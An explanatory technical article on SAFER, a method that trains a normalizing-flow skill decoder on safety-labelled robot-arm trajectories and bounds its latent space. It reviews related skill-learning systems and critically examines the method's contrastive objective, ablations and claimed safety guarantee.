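# Reinforcement learning with skills learned from safety-labelled trajectories

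## Skills, offline data and safety labels

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, a program that controls a robot, a vehicle or a game character, learns a task by trial and error. It acts, receives a numerical score for the result, and adjusts its behaviour to raise later scores. This takes many trials, and on a physical machine some errors break things or hurt people. Starting from recordings of earlier behaviour can reduce the number of trials. A neural network turns the recordings into a space of skills, which are reusable pieces of behaviour, and the agent learns each new task by choosing among those skills instead of working out every motor command from scratch.

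Three well-known systems that learn skills from offline data appeared in 2020, and none of them used safety labels. *SAFER* (Slack, Chow and colleagues, 2022) used trajectories in which each step was labelled as safe or unsafe, and used the labels to help shape the skills. Its experiments were on a simulated robot arm, and nearly all the evidence on such methods comes from simulation.

### States, actions and rewards

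In SAFER's tasks, which imitate the board game Operation, a robot arm has to lift an object out of a container without touching the container. Slack and colleagues built 40 versions in PyBullet, a physics simulator, with different objects and with containers of random height and width.

The standard description of such a task is the Markov decision process, which *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2025) defines by five parts. The state s is the situation at one moment, here a camera image of 48 by 48 pixels. The action a is what the agent does next, here a command to the arm and its gripper. A transition rule gives the probability of each next state, given the current state and action. The reward r(s, a) scores each step. Here the arm loses a point at every step while the task is unfinished and gains one when the object comes out.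 A discount factor γ, usually a little below 1, makes later rewards count for less.

A policy π is the agent's rule of behaviour, a probability for each action in each state. Running a policy produces a trajectory, a sequence of states and the actions taken in them. Learning is a search for the policy with the largest expected return,

J(π) = E[ Σ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ) ],

where t counts the steps and E is the average over the trajectories that π produces.

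Offline data are trajectories collected beforehand, which a system can learn from without acting. For the arm, Slack and colleagues collected 1,000,000 steps using a script that moves the gripper towards the object, with random noise added to the commands for variety. Each step has two labels, one for whether it violated the safety rule and one for whether it belonged to a successful run. Both labels are needed because an arm can scrape the side of the container and still get the object out.

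### Two ways of stating safety

Slack and colleagues write the safety rule as a function ω(s, a), which equals 1 if action a violates the rule in state s and 0 otherwise. The policy must keep the average of ω at or below a threshold ε in each state. Because ω is either 0 or 1, that average is the probability of a violation at that step.

The more popular statement adds up costs over time. A constrained Markov decision process, which Eitan Altman introduced in 1999, has a cost function c(s, a) alongside the reward, and a limit d. The agent must

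maximise J(π) subject to C(π) = E[ Σ γᵗ c(sₜ, aₜ) ] ≤ d.

Costs can be graded, so a light touch might have a cost of 1 and a hard knock a cost of 10. A common method, which Kushwaha and colleagues set out, gives cost a weight λ, and the agent treats r − λc as an ordinary reward. The weight rises when the policy's cost is over the limit and falls when it is under. Neural-network policies came later. In *Constrained Policy Optimization*, Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017) trained networks with thousands of parameters on constrained control tasks, although their practical algorithm satisfied the constraints only approximately.

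A cumulative limit applies to an average. *Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025) points out that it gives a statistical guarantee and does not prohibit any individual violation. Suppose the limit is an average of one step in contact with the container per run, with no discounting. An arm meets this limit if it touches the side for one step on every run, or if it avoids contact on nineteen runs and grinds along the wall for twenty steps on the next. A per-step threshold has a different weakness because small probabilities accumulate. With an independent 1 percent chance of a touch at each step, the arm has roughly a 40 percent chance of at least one touch in 50 steps.

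The probability that a run contains any violation cannot exceed the expected number of violations in it. Keeping the expected number at or below 0.05 per run therefore keeps the chance of any violation at or below 5 percent. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) uses this inequality to relate several of the seven formulations it compares. The strictest of these require the cost to stay under its threshold at every step with probability one, which is appropriate for, say, a torque that would wreck a motor the first time it occurred.

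The safety information available to the agent matters as much as how the safety rule is defined. *Conditional Sequence Modeling for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) formalises offline safe reinforcement learning as finding a high-return policy that keeps costs within a limit, using only a fixed set of trajectories with recorded rewards and costs. In SAFER's setting, the agent can practise the new task, but it is rewarded only for success and gets no signal when it breaks the safety rule. All its information about safety comes from labelled recordings of other tasks, and it can apply that information to the new task only through the skills learned from those recordings.

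### A frozen decoder and a policy above it

The design has two levels. The lower level is a decoder f, a network trained on the offline data, after which its weights are fixed. It takes a latent vector z (a short list of numbers), usually together with the current state s, and outputs an action a = f(z; s). The upper level is a high-level policy π(z | s), which learns the new task by ordinary reinforcement learning, except that it picks a latent vector instead of an action.

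Suppose the arm faces a container whose shape is not in the recordings. The high-level policy receives the camera image and draws a z. The decoder combines z with the same image to produce a command, the arm moves, and the simulator returns a new image and a reward. The learning algorithm stores the image, z, the reward and the next image, and uses them to adjust only the high-level policy. For this algorithm, the decoder is part of the environment and works as a set of controls that respond sensibly.

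A policy that chooses latent vectors for a skill decoder can learn a new task in fewer trials than one that chooses joint commands. Random latent vectors passed through a good decoder make a robot arm reach and grasp, whereas random joint commands make it flail, and flailing may never produce a reward if the reward comes only at the end of a successful lift. The decoder also limits the damage an untrained policy can do, provided that it seldom turns a latent vector into dangerous behaviour. If it often does, the danger affects every new task that uses the decoder.

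### Variational autoencoders

The early systems took their decoders from two families of generative model, meaning a model that fits a probability distribution to examples and can then produce new ones. One is the variational autoencoder, from Kingma and Welling (2013), in *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes*. It consists of two networks. An encoder q(z | x) maps an example x, such as a stretch of arm movement, to a small cloud of latent vectors, normally a Gaussian with a mean and a spread. A decoder p(x | z) maps a latent vector back to an example. Training raises a lower bound on the log-probability of the data:

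log p(x) ≥ E[ log p(x | z) ] − KL( q(z | x) ‖ p(z) ).

The first term rewards accurate reconstruction of a movement after it has been encoded and decoded. In the second term, KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another and is zero when they are identical. Here it compares the encoder's distribution with a fixed prior p(z), usually a standard normal distribution. With that prior, a one-dimensional normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ incurs a penalty of ½(μ² + σ² − 1 − log σ²). The penalty is zero when μ = 0 and σ = 1, and rises to 2 if μ moves to 2 while σ stays at 1.

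The two terms conflict. With reconstruction alone, the encoder could scatter movements across the latent space with gaps between them, and a vector from a gap might decode to nonsense. If the penalty is too heavy, the encoder outputs the prior distribution for every movement, so z carries no information about the movement. Many implementations therefore multiply the penalty by a tuned weight β.

### Normalizing flows

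The other family is the normalizing flow, which Papamakarios, Nalisnick and colleagues (2019), in *Normalizing Flows for Probabilistic Modeling and Inference*, describe as warping one distribution into another. A flow has a single map, and the map must be invertible and smooth in both directions. For an action a in state s, with z = f⁻¹(a; s), the probability density is

p(a | s) = p(z) · | det( ∂z / ∂a ) |.

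The determinant corrects for stretching. If the map doubles every distance along a line, so that a = 2z, the same probability covers twice the length and the density halves. In several dimensions, the matrix of partial derivatives, called the Jacobian, describes how the map stretches and twists a small region, and its determinant gives the change in volume. Stacking simple invertible layers can produce very complicated distributions, and the formula still holds exactly. Training adjusts the map until the recorded actions have high density.

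A flow must be invertible, so z has as many dimensions as a, and the flow cannot reduce the number of dimensions as an autoencoder can. Instead, it maps actions that are common in the data near the centre of the latent space, where most of the probability lies, and rare actions far from it. Invertibility matters for safety in two ways. First, the flow gives the exact density of any action, whereas the autoencoder gives only a bound, so training can directly lower the density of a particular unsafe action. Second, every action has a latent vector, including unsafe ones such as driving the gripper into the wall.

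### Three early systems

Pertsch, Lee and Lim (2020), in *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning with Learned Skill Priors*, built SPiRL around skills that last several steps. A skill in SPiRL is a sequence of H actions in a row. A variational autoencoder compresses each sequence into ten numbers, and its decoder reproduces the sequence from those numbers alone, without the current state. Ten numbers can still encode an enormous variety of skills, most of them pointless in any given situation, so a further network, the skill prior, predicts from the current state which latent vectors are likely. The high-level policy then maximises reward minus a penalty for departing from that prediction:

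E[ Σ ( r̃(sₜ, zₜ) − α KL( π(z | sₜ) ‖ p(z | sₜ) ) ) ],

where r̃ is the reward summed over the H steps, p(z | sₜ) is the skill prior, and α sets the strength of the penalty.

SPiRL's three main tests were all transfer tests in simulation. In the first, the agent learned skills in small mazes and then had to cross one four times as large. In the second, it learned from stacks of five blocks and then had to stack eleven. In the third, it had to carry out a sequence of four kitchen manipulations that was not among the 400 recorded sequences. Only SPiRL reached the goal in the maze. An agent with the same skills but without the prior failed because skills drawn at random often ran it into walls.

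*OPAL* (Ajay, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) used a similar autoencoder for a different problem, in which the agent must learn the task from recordings alone, without practising. The encoder compresses ten steps of states and actions into a latent vector of eight numbers, and the decoder takes the current state as input at every step. Ajay and colleagues then rewrote the dataset so that each ten-step piece became a single transition with a starting state, a latent vector, the total reward and the state at the end. They trained the high-level policy on these long transitions using conservative Q-learning, an existing offline algorithm.

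Adding OPAL to conservative Q-learning raised a simulated four-legged robot's success rate from 14.9 to 70.3 percent in a large maze and from 53.7 to 81.1 percent in a medium one. The recordings came from the same mazes, so only the goal was new. The gain disappeared when the skills were one step long, which suggests that it came mostly from longer skills shortening the chain of decisions. Ajay and colleagues also proved a bound on how far the return from using the skills can fall below that of the best possible policy. The bound grows with the decoder's reconstruction error and with the distance between the best policy and the policies that produced the data, and safety labels do not remove this dependence on the data.

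SAFER builds directly on the third system, PARROT. *Parrot* (Singh, Liu and colleagues, 2020) dropped the multi-step skills and trained a normalizing flow over single actions given a camera image. The high-level policy initially draws z from a standard normal distribution, so its first attempts already resemble the recorded behaviour. Because the map is invertible, the policy can in principle reach any action. Singh and colleagues note that an autoencoder's latent space does not guarantee this.

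PARROT solved all of the simulated grasping and placing tasks it was tested on, which used objects absent from the data. Soft actor-critic, a standard algorithm that started from scratch, made no progress on any of them. In a further experiment, PARROT trained on grasping alone and then did badly at picking objects up and placing them elsewhere, because placing requires the gripper to open and no recording showed that. Since the mapping from latent vectors to actions is invertible, opening the gripper still had a latent vector, but one so improbable that the policy hardly ever tried it.

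The multi-step design is still in use. In *Leveraging Skills from Unlabeled Prior Data for Efficient Online Exploration*, Wilcoxson, Li and colleagues (2024) kept the autoencoder over short segments, with skills of four steps, and reused the recordings while the agent practised the new task. They also removed SPiRL's penalty for straying from the skill prior and reported much better results without it. The penalty was meant to speed up learning, and designers drop it when it does not, though it can look like a safety device because it holds the agent to familiar behaviour.

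### Common behaviour and safe behaviour

SPiRL, OPAL and PARROT all make recorded behaviour likely, but how often a behaviour appears in the recordings is a poor guide to its safety. Pertsch and colleagues trained SPiRL's skill prior to cover every skill observed in a situation, including any that hit a wall. In their conclusion, they suggested that skill priors learned from human demonstrations could steer exploration away from danger, though that depends on the demonstrations. In one of their own experiments, which tested learning from mediocre data, the maze recordings contained an average of 2.5 wall collisions per trajectory. The agent trained on them still reached a distant goal every time, which was the measure of success.

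Singh and colleagues filtered PARROT's data for success, keeping trajectories that ended with an object grasped or moved, regardless of what the arm bumped into on the way. They left safe exploration to future work.

Slack and colleagues argue that deleting the unsafe steps and training on the rest can backfire. Unsafe actions then become out of distribution, meaning unlike anything in the training data. Deep generative models are known to handle such inputs badly, in some cases giving them higher likelihood than familiar ones. On held-out data from the grasping tasks, they found that PARROT assigned high likelihood to unsafe actions. The similarity between safe and unsafe movements may also contribute. A movement that grazes the container can differ by a few millimetres from one that clears it, and the safe recordings don't show where the boundary lies. A smooth distribution fitted to the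 safe movement will therefore also give the unsafe one substantial probability.

Safety labels distinguish safe actions from unsafe ones, but a model can learn this distinction only if the unsafe steps stay in the dataset as examples of what to avoid. The training objective then needs a second term that lowers the probability of actions labelled unsafe, while the first term raises the probability of the others.

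## Training a skill space to separate safe from unsafe actions

Slack and colleagues keep the unsafe steps in SAFER's dataset because generative models can assign high likelihood to unfamiliar inputs, as researchers found with images. If models of robot actions behave the same way, a decoder trained only on safe grasps could assign high likelihood to actions that cause a collision.

### Unfamiliar inputs with high likelihood

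Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, trained a flow on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of animals and vehicles, and computed the likelihood of photographs of house numbers. The flow assigned the house numbers a higher likelihood than new photographs of animals and vehicles (2.39 bits per colour value against 3.46, where fewer bits mean higher likelihood). The same error occurred with a variational autoencoder and a model that generates images pixel by pixel. A flow trained on house numbers did not assign a higher likelihood to the animals and vehicles.

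Fitting the training data well does not prevent this. In *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2020) prove that for any bounded density there is another with the same value at every training example and arbitrarily high values at any finite set of other points, so the two have identical training scores. For the robot arm, this means that two decoders could fit the safe recordings equally well while only one of them makes the gripper likely to hit the wall. The network's architecture and the training procedure determine which decoder is learned. On images, Kirichenko and colleagues found that flows rely heavily on the similarity of neighbouring pixels, which is as high in images of house numbers as in images of dogs.

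More recent work on images has not eliminated the problem. Kim (2026), in *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection*, still describes it as common in flows. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) reports that diffusion transformers, a newer family of image generators, can also fail badly. In another experiment from that paper, a simple density model of image features got better at detecting unfamiliar images as the researchers worsened its fit to the training data.

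A SAFER action is a command to an arm with five degrees of freedom and a gripper, so it has far fewer dimensions than a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072. In *Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?*, Kim, Phee and Yoon (2026) tested flows on 47 tabular datasets, most with fewer than 100 columns, and found that the reversal was rare. On average, a normal example had a higher likelihood than an anomalous one in about 86 percent of pairs. Kirichenko and colleagues reported only 6 percent for a flow trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on house numbers. Kim and colleagues attribute the difference to the lower dimension of tables and the weaker correlations between their columns. They count a reversal only when most of the 13 rival methods do clearly better than the flow, a lenient definition that excludes datasets on which every method struggles.

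The image results therefore give SAFER's premise only weak support. A flow over a few numbers will probably assign a low likelihood to a wild swing of the arm. Movements that nearly match safe ones are more likely to cause trouble. Even on two physics datasets with only 15 and 50 columns, Kirichenko and colleagues found that unfamiliar examples had lower likelihoods on average than familiar ones, but that the two ranges overlapped substantially.

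Unfamiliar camera images are a separate risk. SAFER's flow models the density of actions given the image, so it compares actions within one situation but does not measure how familiar the situation is. If an image is unlike any in the recordings, the flow still ranks the possible actions, but its training does not guarantee that the ranking is sensible.

### The held-out test

Slack and colleagues checked the premise on held-out data from one simulated grasping task. For both PARROT and SAFER, they set a minimum log-likelihood and computed the percentage of unsafe state-action pairs above it. Unsafe pairs were concentrated in PARROT's high-likelihood region, even though they had trained it only on safe steps from successful runs. SAFER gave unsafe pairs much lower likelihood.

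The thresholds marked on their plot are −4.59, −4.61, −7.09 and −254.59. These match, to within about 0.01, the log-densities of a five-dimensional standard normal distribution at the points whose coordinates are all 0.01, all 0.1, all 1 and all 10. So the test appears to have measured how close each pair lies to the centre of the latent space, without including the determinant that turns a latent density into an action density. This is arguably the more useful measurement for a skill method, because an untrained high-level policy draws most of its latent vectors from near the centre.

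It does weaken the link to the image findings. The log-density of a flow is the sum of a latent part, log p(z), and the logarithm of the determinant. When Nalisnick and colleagues separated the two for their standard flow, the house numbers had a slightly lower latent part than the animals and vehicles, and the determinant reversed the order. Flows with a constant determinant also showed the reversal, so the determinant can't be the whole explanation. If PARROT's unsafe actions lie near the centre of its latent space, the simplest explanation is that they resemble the safe ones.

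The percentages also need to be compared with the share of unsafe pairs in the whole held-out set. If 40 percent of all held-out pairs are unsafe, a model that ignores safety will have about 40 percent unsafe pairs in its high-likelihood region. That is bad for a robot, but it doesn't show that the model is biased toward unsafe actions. The plot is good evidence that safe-only training failed to keep unsafe actions out of the high-likelihood region, but much weaker evidence that removing the unsafe steps made those actions *more* likely.

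Consistent with this, Slack and colleagues observed spikes in PARROT's safety violations at the start of training on a later task, when the high-level policy has learned little and still mostly chooses actions that the decoder makes likely.

### A decoder with a safety variable

SAFER's decoder is a flow like PARROT's with one more input, a short vector c called the safety variable. The action is a = f(z; s, c), and its density p(a | s, c) comes from the same determinant formula as before.

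The flow is a Real NVP. Each layer leaves part of the vector unchanged, passes that part through a neural network, and uses the output to scale and shift the rest. The layer is easy to invert because the scale and shift can be recomputed from the unchanged part. The determinant is the product of the scaling factors. SAFER stacks three of these layers, and a separate image network first condenses the camera picture into a vector.

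The safety variable is there because the same action can be safe in one setting and dangerous in another. For example, Slack and colleagues note that a household robot can safely drop a sponge but not a cast-iron pot. The current image may also leave out something important, such as a person or animal that has just moved out of view, but earlier images can show where they were.

A second network infers c from a window Λ of recent states. It is a transformer, an architecture designed for sequences. In the chosen version, the window length is 16 and c has eight components. The network outputs a mean and a spread for each component, which define a Gaussian distribution q(c | Λ). SAFER samples c from this distribution during training and uses the mean when the agent later acts. At the start of a run, when there are too few past states, zeros fill the rest of the window.

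The window contains only states, with no safety labels, which would be unavailable on a new task anyway. Whether c represents anything about safety depends entirely on the training objective.

### The chance constraint

The objective starts from a bound like the one used for variational autoencoders. For an action a⁺ that is safe and comes from a successful run, SAFER maximises

E[ log p(a⁺ | s, c) ] − KL( q(c | Λ) ‖ p(c) ),

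where E averages over draws of c from q(c | Λ), and p(c) is a fixed prior. The first part rewards the decoder for making the safe action likely. The KL part charges the transformer for every departure from the prior, so it is worth putting information into c only if that information improves the prediction of actions by more than it costs.

Nothing so far involves unsafe actions. Slack and colleagues bring them in through a chance constraint, a requirement that a condition hold with at least a given probability. For a recorded unsafe action a⁻, the full problem is to maximise

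E[ log p(a⁺ | s, c) ] − KL( q(c | Λ) ‖ p(c) ) − λ′ξ

subject to P( p(a⁻ | s, c) > δ ) ≤ ξ.

Here δ is a ceiling on the density of the unsafe action. (The original notation is ε, which also denotes the per-step threshold on violations.) The variable ξ is the fraction of draws of c for which the density may exceed δ, and the weight λ′ sets the penalty for increasing ξ. If ξ is 0.05, the density must stay at or below δ for at least 95 percent of draws.

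The constraint puts a ceiling on the density of the unsafe actions in the recordings, but it does not limit how often the robot does something unsafe. A density gives a probability only when integrated over a region of actions. The probability in the constraint is over random draws of c and does not depend on the physical outcome of an action. An unrecorded action, even one a millimetre from a recorded one, is affected only to the extent that the flow is smooth.

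### From the constraint to the contrastive objective

This kind of constraint is awkward to train on because a small change to the network usually leaves each density on the same side of the ceiling, which doesn't show how to adjust the network. Slack and colleagues replace the constraint in three steps.

They first remove ξ. For any given network, the cheapest permitted value of ξ is the probability itself, so the problem becomes maximising

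E[ log p(a⁺ | s, c) ] − KL( q(c | Λ) ‖ p(c) ) − λ′ P( p(a⁻ | s, c) > δ ).

Next they apply Markov's inequality, which limits how often a quantity that is never negative can be much larger than its average. If the average is 1, for instance, the quantity can exceed 10 at most a tenth of the time. A density is never negative, so

P( p(a⁻ | s, c) > δ ) ≤ E[ p(a⁻ | s, c) ] / δ.

Putting the right-hand side in place of the probability can only increase the penalty, and so can only lower the objective. The result is a genuine lower bound on the original problem:

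E[ log p(a⁺ | s, c) − (λ′/δ) p(a⁻ | s, c) ] − KL( q(c | Λ) ‖ p(c) ).

Raising this quantity raises a lower bound on the original objective. This step is correct, but the bound can be loose. If the average density of the unsafe action is three times the ceiling, the inequality only shows that a probability is at most 3, which is true of any probability.

In the last step they write λ for λ′/δ and replace the density of the unsafe action by its logarithm, for numerical stability. This gives what they call the SAFER contrastive objective:

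E[ log p(a⁺ | s, c) − λ log p(a⁻ | s, c) ] − KL( q(c | Λ) ‖ p(c) ).

"Contrastive" means that training raises the likelihood of one kind of example and lowers that of another. Slack and colleagues describe this final form as a lower bound too, but the derivation fails at this step.

### What the logarithm changes

The logarithm of a positive number is always smaller than the number, so subtracting λ log p(a⁻) takes away less than subtracting λ p(a⁻), and the new objective is always higher than the valid bound. It is often higher than the original objective too. The original objective can never exceed E[ log p(a⁺) ] − KL, because its penalty is never negative. When the density of the unsafe action is below 1, its logarithm is negative, and subtracting it raises the contrastive objective above that limit.

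The contrastive objective also has no upper limit. As the density of an unsafe action approaches zero, its logarithm goes to minus infinity, so pushing the action further away always raises the score. The logarithm of the normal density falls with the square of the distance from the centre of the latent space, so a decoder can keep raising its score by moving the latent vectors of unsafe actions outwards, long after any policy would have stopped choosing those actions. In the valid bound, the penalty shrinks to zero as the density does, so training can then improve other things.

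The logarithm still has a practical argument in its favour. If an unsafe action has a log-density of −20, its density is about two billionths, and the valid bound exerts almost no pressure to lower it. That is fine if −20 is low enough, but early in training a log-density can be very low by accident, and the network then learns little from the example. With the logarithm, each example pushes on the log-density with the same force λ, whatever its current value, which makes learning easier at first but causes the runaway later.

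Slack and colleagues note that the unsafe term is unbounded and can cause numerical instability when the density gets too small. Their remedies are gradient clipping, which caps the size of each update, and freezing the unsafe term if it starts to diverge. The values of λ they tried, 0.0001 and 0.00001, are also very small. At λ = 0.0001, lowering the log-density of an unsafe action by 10,000 improves the objective only as much as raising the log-density of a safe action by 1. A small λ therefore slows the divergence, but the objective still has no maximum.

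Some idealised arithmetic shows where such a small weight can have an effect. Imagine a decoder flexible enough to fit any distribution, and fix one state and one value of c. Let P⁺(a) and P⁻(a) be the densities of safe and unsafe actions in the recordings. The part of the objective that depends on the decoder is then the integral of

( P⁺(a) − λ P⁻(a) ) log p(a).

When λ is 0.0001 and safe and unsafe recordings are equally dense, the unsafe term lowers the weight on an action by only one part in 10,000. The bracket becomes negative only where unsafe recordings are more than 10,000 times as dense as safe ones, which in practice means where there are almost no safe recordings. There, the objective keeps pushing the density towards zero. By this reasoning, the unsafe term suppresses regions that contain only unsafe actions and has little effect where the two kinds mix. A real network cannot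 adjust each region independently, so lowering the density in one region will also affect its neighbours.

The arithmetic suggests one reason why c might matter so much. If a movement clears a wide container but hits a narrow one, a decoder that cannot distinguish the containers receives both safe and unsafe examples of the same movement. Once it can distinguish them, the examples separate and even a tiny λ can have an effect.

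Kirichenko and colleagues had already described a bounded version of this idea in an appendix. They trained flows to raise the likelihood of one image collection and lower that of another, using the same difference of log-likelihoods. Once an unwanted image's log-likelihood fell below a fixed threshold, such as −100,000 for colour images, it dropped out of the objective and training stopped lowering its likelihood. They could give both collections equal weight, and every pair they tried separated cleanly. The threshold serves the same purpose as SAFER's freezing, but applies automatically instead of requiring an intervention.

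The appendix also describes a flow trained to assign higher likelihood to CIFAR-10 than to photographs of celebrities. It separated the two, but gave images of house numbers about the same likelihood as CIFAR-10, so lowering the likelihood of one unwanted dataset did not lower that of others. Similarly, a robot's decoder could learn to avoid the kinds of collision in its recordings without avoiding new kinds. SAFER's experiments do not test this because the recordings came from all 40 grasping tasks, including the six later used for evaluation.

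The lack of a maximum also creates a theoretical problem. Slack and colleagues prove a safety property of SAFER's latent bound by assuming that the decoder's parameters are optimal for the contrastive objective, but an objective that can always be improved has no optimal parameters. The parameters that training produces depend on when the unsafe term is frozen and when the updates stop.

### The training procedure

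Each update uses a batch of safe examples and a batch of unsafe ones. Each example consists of a state, an action and the window of preceding states. The unsafe examples come from a separate part of the dataset, so an unsafe action usually comes with a different image from the safe action it is paired with in the formula. Slack and colleagues advise against collecting unsafe examples by running an unsafe policy on a real machine, and suggest using simulation or existing records instead.

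For each example, the transformer produces a distribution over c, and the procedure draws a value from it. It computes this value as the mean plus the spread times random noise (the reparameterisation trick), so that gradients can pass through the sampling step to the transformer. The flow then computes the log-density of each action. The pseudocode subtracts two KL terms, one for the windows in the safe batch and one for the windows in the unsafe batch, although the written objective has only one.

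The KL terms have full weight, while the unsafe log-density is multiplied by at most 0.0001, so adding one unit of information to c because of an unsafe example is worthwhile only if it lowers that example's log-density by at least 10,000. Given these weights, most of the information in c is probably there because it helps predict safe and successful actions. It may describe the container or the stage of the grasp as much as any hazard, although Slack and colleagues write that the objective forces c to contain useful information about safety.

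Training ran for 500,000 steps and was easily destabilised. The Adam optimiser diverged in some cases, so Slack and colleagues switched to plain gradient descent with momentum, which diverged less often. Training was more stable with eight components for c than with 32 or 64. A learning rate of 0.0001 made training converge much faster with little loss of stability. The other settings, including the choice between the two values of λ, made relatively little difference. After training, Slack and colleagues froze both the flow and the transformer.

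### Removing parts of the method

The ablations, experiments that remove one part of a system to find out what it contributes, were all run on the simulated grasping tasks. When the safety variable was removed and the rest of the contrastive objective kept, the success rate never rose above 10 percent on the two tasks tried, and violations were relatively high. With the variable, the results table reports 87.4 percent success on one task and 54.4 percent on the other. (The accompanying text reports 60 percent or more for both, which contradicts the second figure.) The gap is large either way. The improvement in success is more surprising than the improvement in safety, because the variable was introduced to deal with hazards, and it fits the suspicion that c carries general information about the task.

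Another ablation kept c but made it an ordinary vector, with no random draw and no KL penalty. Training quickly diverged, and a search over λ, the learning rate and the size of the flow did not fix it. One plausible reason is that the KL penalty keeps c near the prior, and without it c becomes another quantity that the network can increase without limit to raise an unbounded reward. However, the ablation removed the random draw and the penalty together, so it does not show which of them had kept training stable.

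Slack and colleagues also trained PARROT on both safe and unsafe steps from successful runs. This version succeeded less often and committed more violations per step than PARROT trained on safe steps alone, as one would expect of a method that raises the likelihood of everything in its dataset. The result qualifies the argument against safe-only data, since filtering out unsafe steps may have drawbacks but is still better than imitating them.

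The closest thing to a test of the contrastive objective is a comparison between SAFER and a baseline called contextual PARROT, which has the safety variable but no unsafe term and learns only from safe and successful data. The baseline committed more violations than SAFER on all six evaluation tasks and more than ordinary PARROT on five, so the safety variable alone did not make the agent safer and usually made it less safe. The comparison with SAFER probably overstates the effect of the unsafe term, because SAFER's agents also had a latent bound chosen using the unsafe recordings, which could account for part of the difference.

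## Learning a new task inside a bounded skill space

After Slack and colleagues freeze SAFER's flow and transformer, only the high-level policy learns, and it learns each task from scratch by trial and error. The contrastive training is meant to make unsafe actions unlikely when latent vectors are drawn at random, but a policy that learns from reward soon stops choosing them at random. SAFER therefore restricts every component of the latent vector z to between −η and η, where η is the latent bound.

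### The control loop

As with any frozen decoder, the rewards change only the high-level policy, which SAFER trains with soft actor-critic. At each step, a transformer infers the safety variable from the recent images and passes the variable's mean to the flow, which serves as the decoder. The policy then draws a latent vector z from inside the bound, and the flow computes the command a = f(z; s, c).

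After the arm has moved, the simulator also records whether it touched the container. The experimenters count these contacts, but the learning algorithm never uses them. The agent loses a point for every step until the object is out, so it scores higher by scraping the wall if that saves a step, and only the decoder and the bound can prevent it from doing so.

The decoder also receives information that the high-level policy lacks. The safety variable depends on earlier images, while π takes only the current one, so the same z and current image can produce different commands. Standard reinforcement learning assumes that the state and the policy's choice together determine the probabilities of what happens next. That is only approximately true here, though the error is probably small if the camera is fixed and the scene changes slowly.

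### Why the policy needs a limit

Singh and colleagues count the invertibility of PARROT's flow as an advantage because it lets the agent try actions that no recording contains. It also keeps harmful actions within reach, which is a safety problem. Suppose a harmful action has a latent vector whose first component is 6. A standard normal draw exceeds 6 about once in a billion times, so an untrained policy will almost never take that action, but a trained policy can output 6 at every step if the reward favours it. Contrastive training can push a harmful action far from the origin of the latent space, but the policy can still reach it unless the space is bounded to exclude it.

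Designers of other systems limit the latent space too, usually to keep behaviour natural or familiar. *ASE* (2022), a system for physically simulated characters, places all skills on a sphere of radius 1, because a policy that can choose vectors far from the origin may produce unnatural movement. All skills are then equally far from the centre, so that distance can't indicate safety as it does in SAFER. In *PiHand* (2026), Berndt, Xie and colleagues train a decoder on simulated hands handling objects and then explore its latent space with bounded corrections. Their agents learned to catch objects, a task absent from the decoder's training data, with twice the success rate of the best rival method. So a bound need not prevent transfer to a new task, although they measured success and not safety.

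A penalty can also keep a policy near the centre. *Lagrangian Perturbation Diffusion Steering* (2026) describes a policy that chooses the input noise of a frozen action generator, with a hard bound on the noise and a penalty on the size of its changes. In a simulated task with a robot hand and a pen, removing the bound alone did little harm. Removing the penalty made learning unstable and lowered success, and removing both often sent the policy to extreme regions of the latent space. SAFER has no such penalty, so only its bound keeps the policy near the centre.

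The need for a limit depends partly on the decoder. *Steering Your Diffusion Policy with Latent Space Reinforcement Learning* (2025) argues that a diffusion policy, which produces actions by removing noise in stages, turns any input noise into an action like those in its data. If so, the high-level policy could search without restriction. The pen experiment is some evidence against relying on this. The argument does not apply to SAFER's flow, because its latent space contains every action by construction.

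### Fitting the bound to labelled recordings

Slack and colleagues use the labelled recordings to choose η before the agent practises. The user sets a maximum share of unsafe actions inside the bound, such as 15 percent, and starts with a large η. The procedure then repeats three steps.

1. For every recorded step, safe or unsafe, it infers c from the preceding images and runs the flow backwards to find the latent vector, z = f⁻¹(a; s, c). It keeps the vectors inside the current bound. Call their number S.
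2. It draws 0.85 S vectors at random from the safe ones and 0.15 S from the unsafe ones.
3. It sets η to the largest absolute value of any component in this sample.

The repetition stops when the bound settles. It needs no gradients, only labels and an invertible decoder.

The second operation can require more safe vectors than exist. Suppose that 1,000 vectors lie inside the bound, 600 safe and 400 unsafe, and the procedure requires 850 safe ones. The pseudocode does not specify whether it can draw the same vector twice. Without repeats, the sample includes every safe vector, so the bound can never shrink past the outermost of them. With repeats, the sample misses some safe vectors by chance, and the bound gradually shrinks. A simpler method would be to sort all the recorded actions by their largest component and take the largest η at which the unsafe share is still within the ceiling.

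Either method works only if the decoder has separated safe from unsafe actions. If 40 percent of the actions are unsafe at every distance from the centre, no bound of useful size will bring the share down to 15 percent.

Whether a bound meets the ceiling also depends on the dataset's mix of safe and unsafe actions. If a bound keeps half of the safe actions and a tenth of the unsafe ones, and the dataset has equal numbers of each, unsafe actions make up about 17 percent of what remains, which is above a 15 percent ceiling. With nine safe actions for each unsafe one, the share falls to about 2 percent, well below the ceiling, even though the robot, the decoder and the bound are the same. For the same ceiling, a laboratory that deliberately collected examples of collisions would therefore get a tighter bound than one with few collisions on record.

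The same η also applies in every state. Almost any command is safe when the gripper is high above the container, but only a few are safe when it is deep inside a narrow one. The fitted bound averages over both situations, so it will tend to be too tight in the first and too loose in the second. Later methods let the bound depend on the state. Slack and colleagues expect the fitted bound to generalise if the recordings cover most of the situations the agent will meet.

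### The claimed guarantee

Slack and colleagues also state a proposition that, for some η, every latent vector inside the bound decodes to a safe action in every state and for every value of the safety variable. A policy confined to that bound would never commit a violation, whatever reward it was trained to maximize. They sketch a proof from two premises.

The first premise is that every state has at least one safe action. This is often reasonable, but it can fail after a mistake. An arm already pressed against the container may still be touching it one step later, whatever the next command is.

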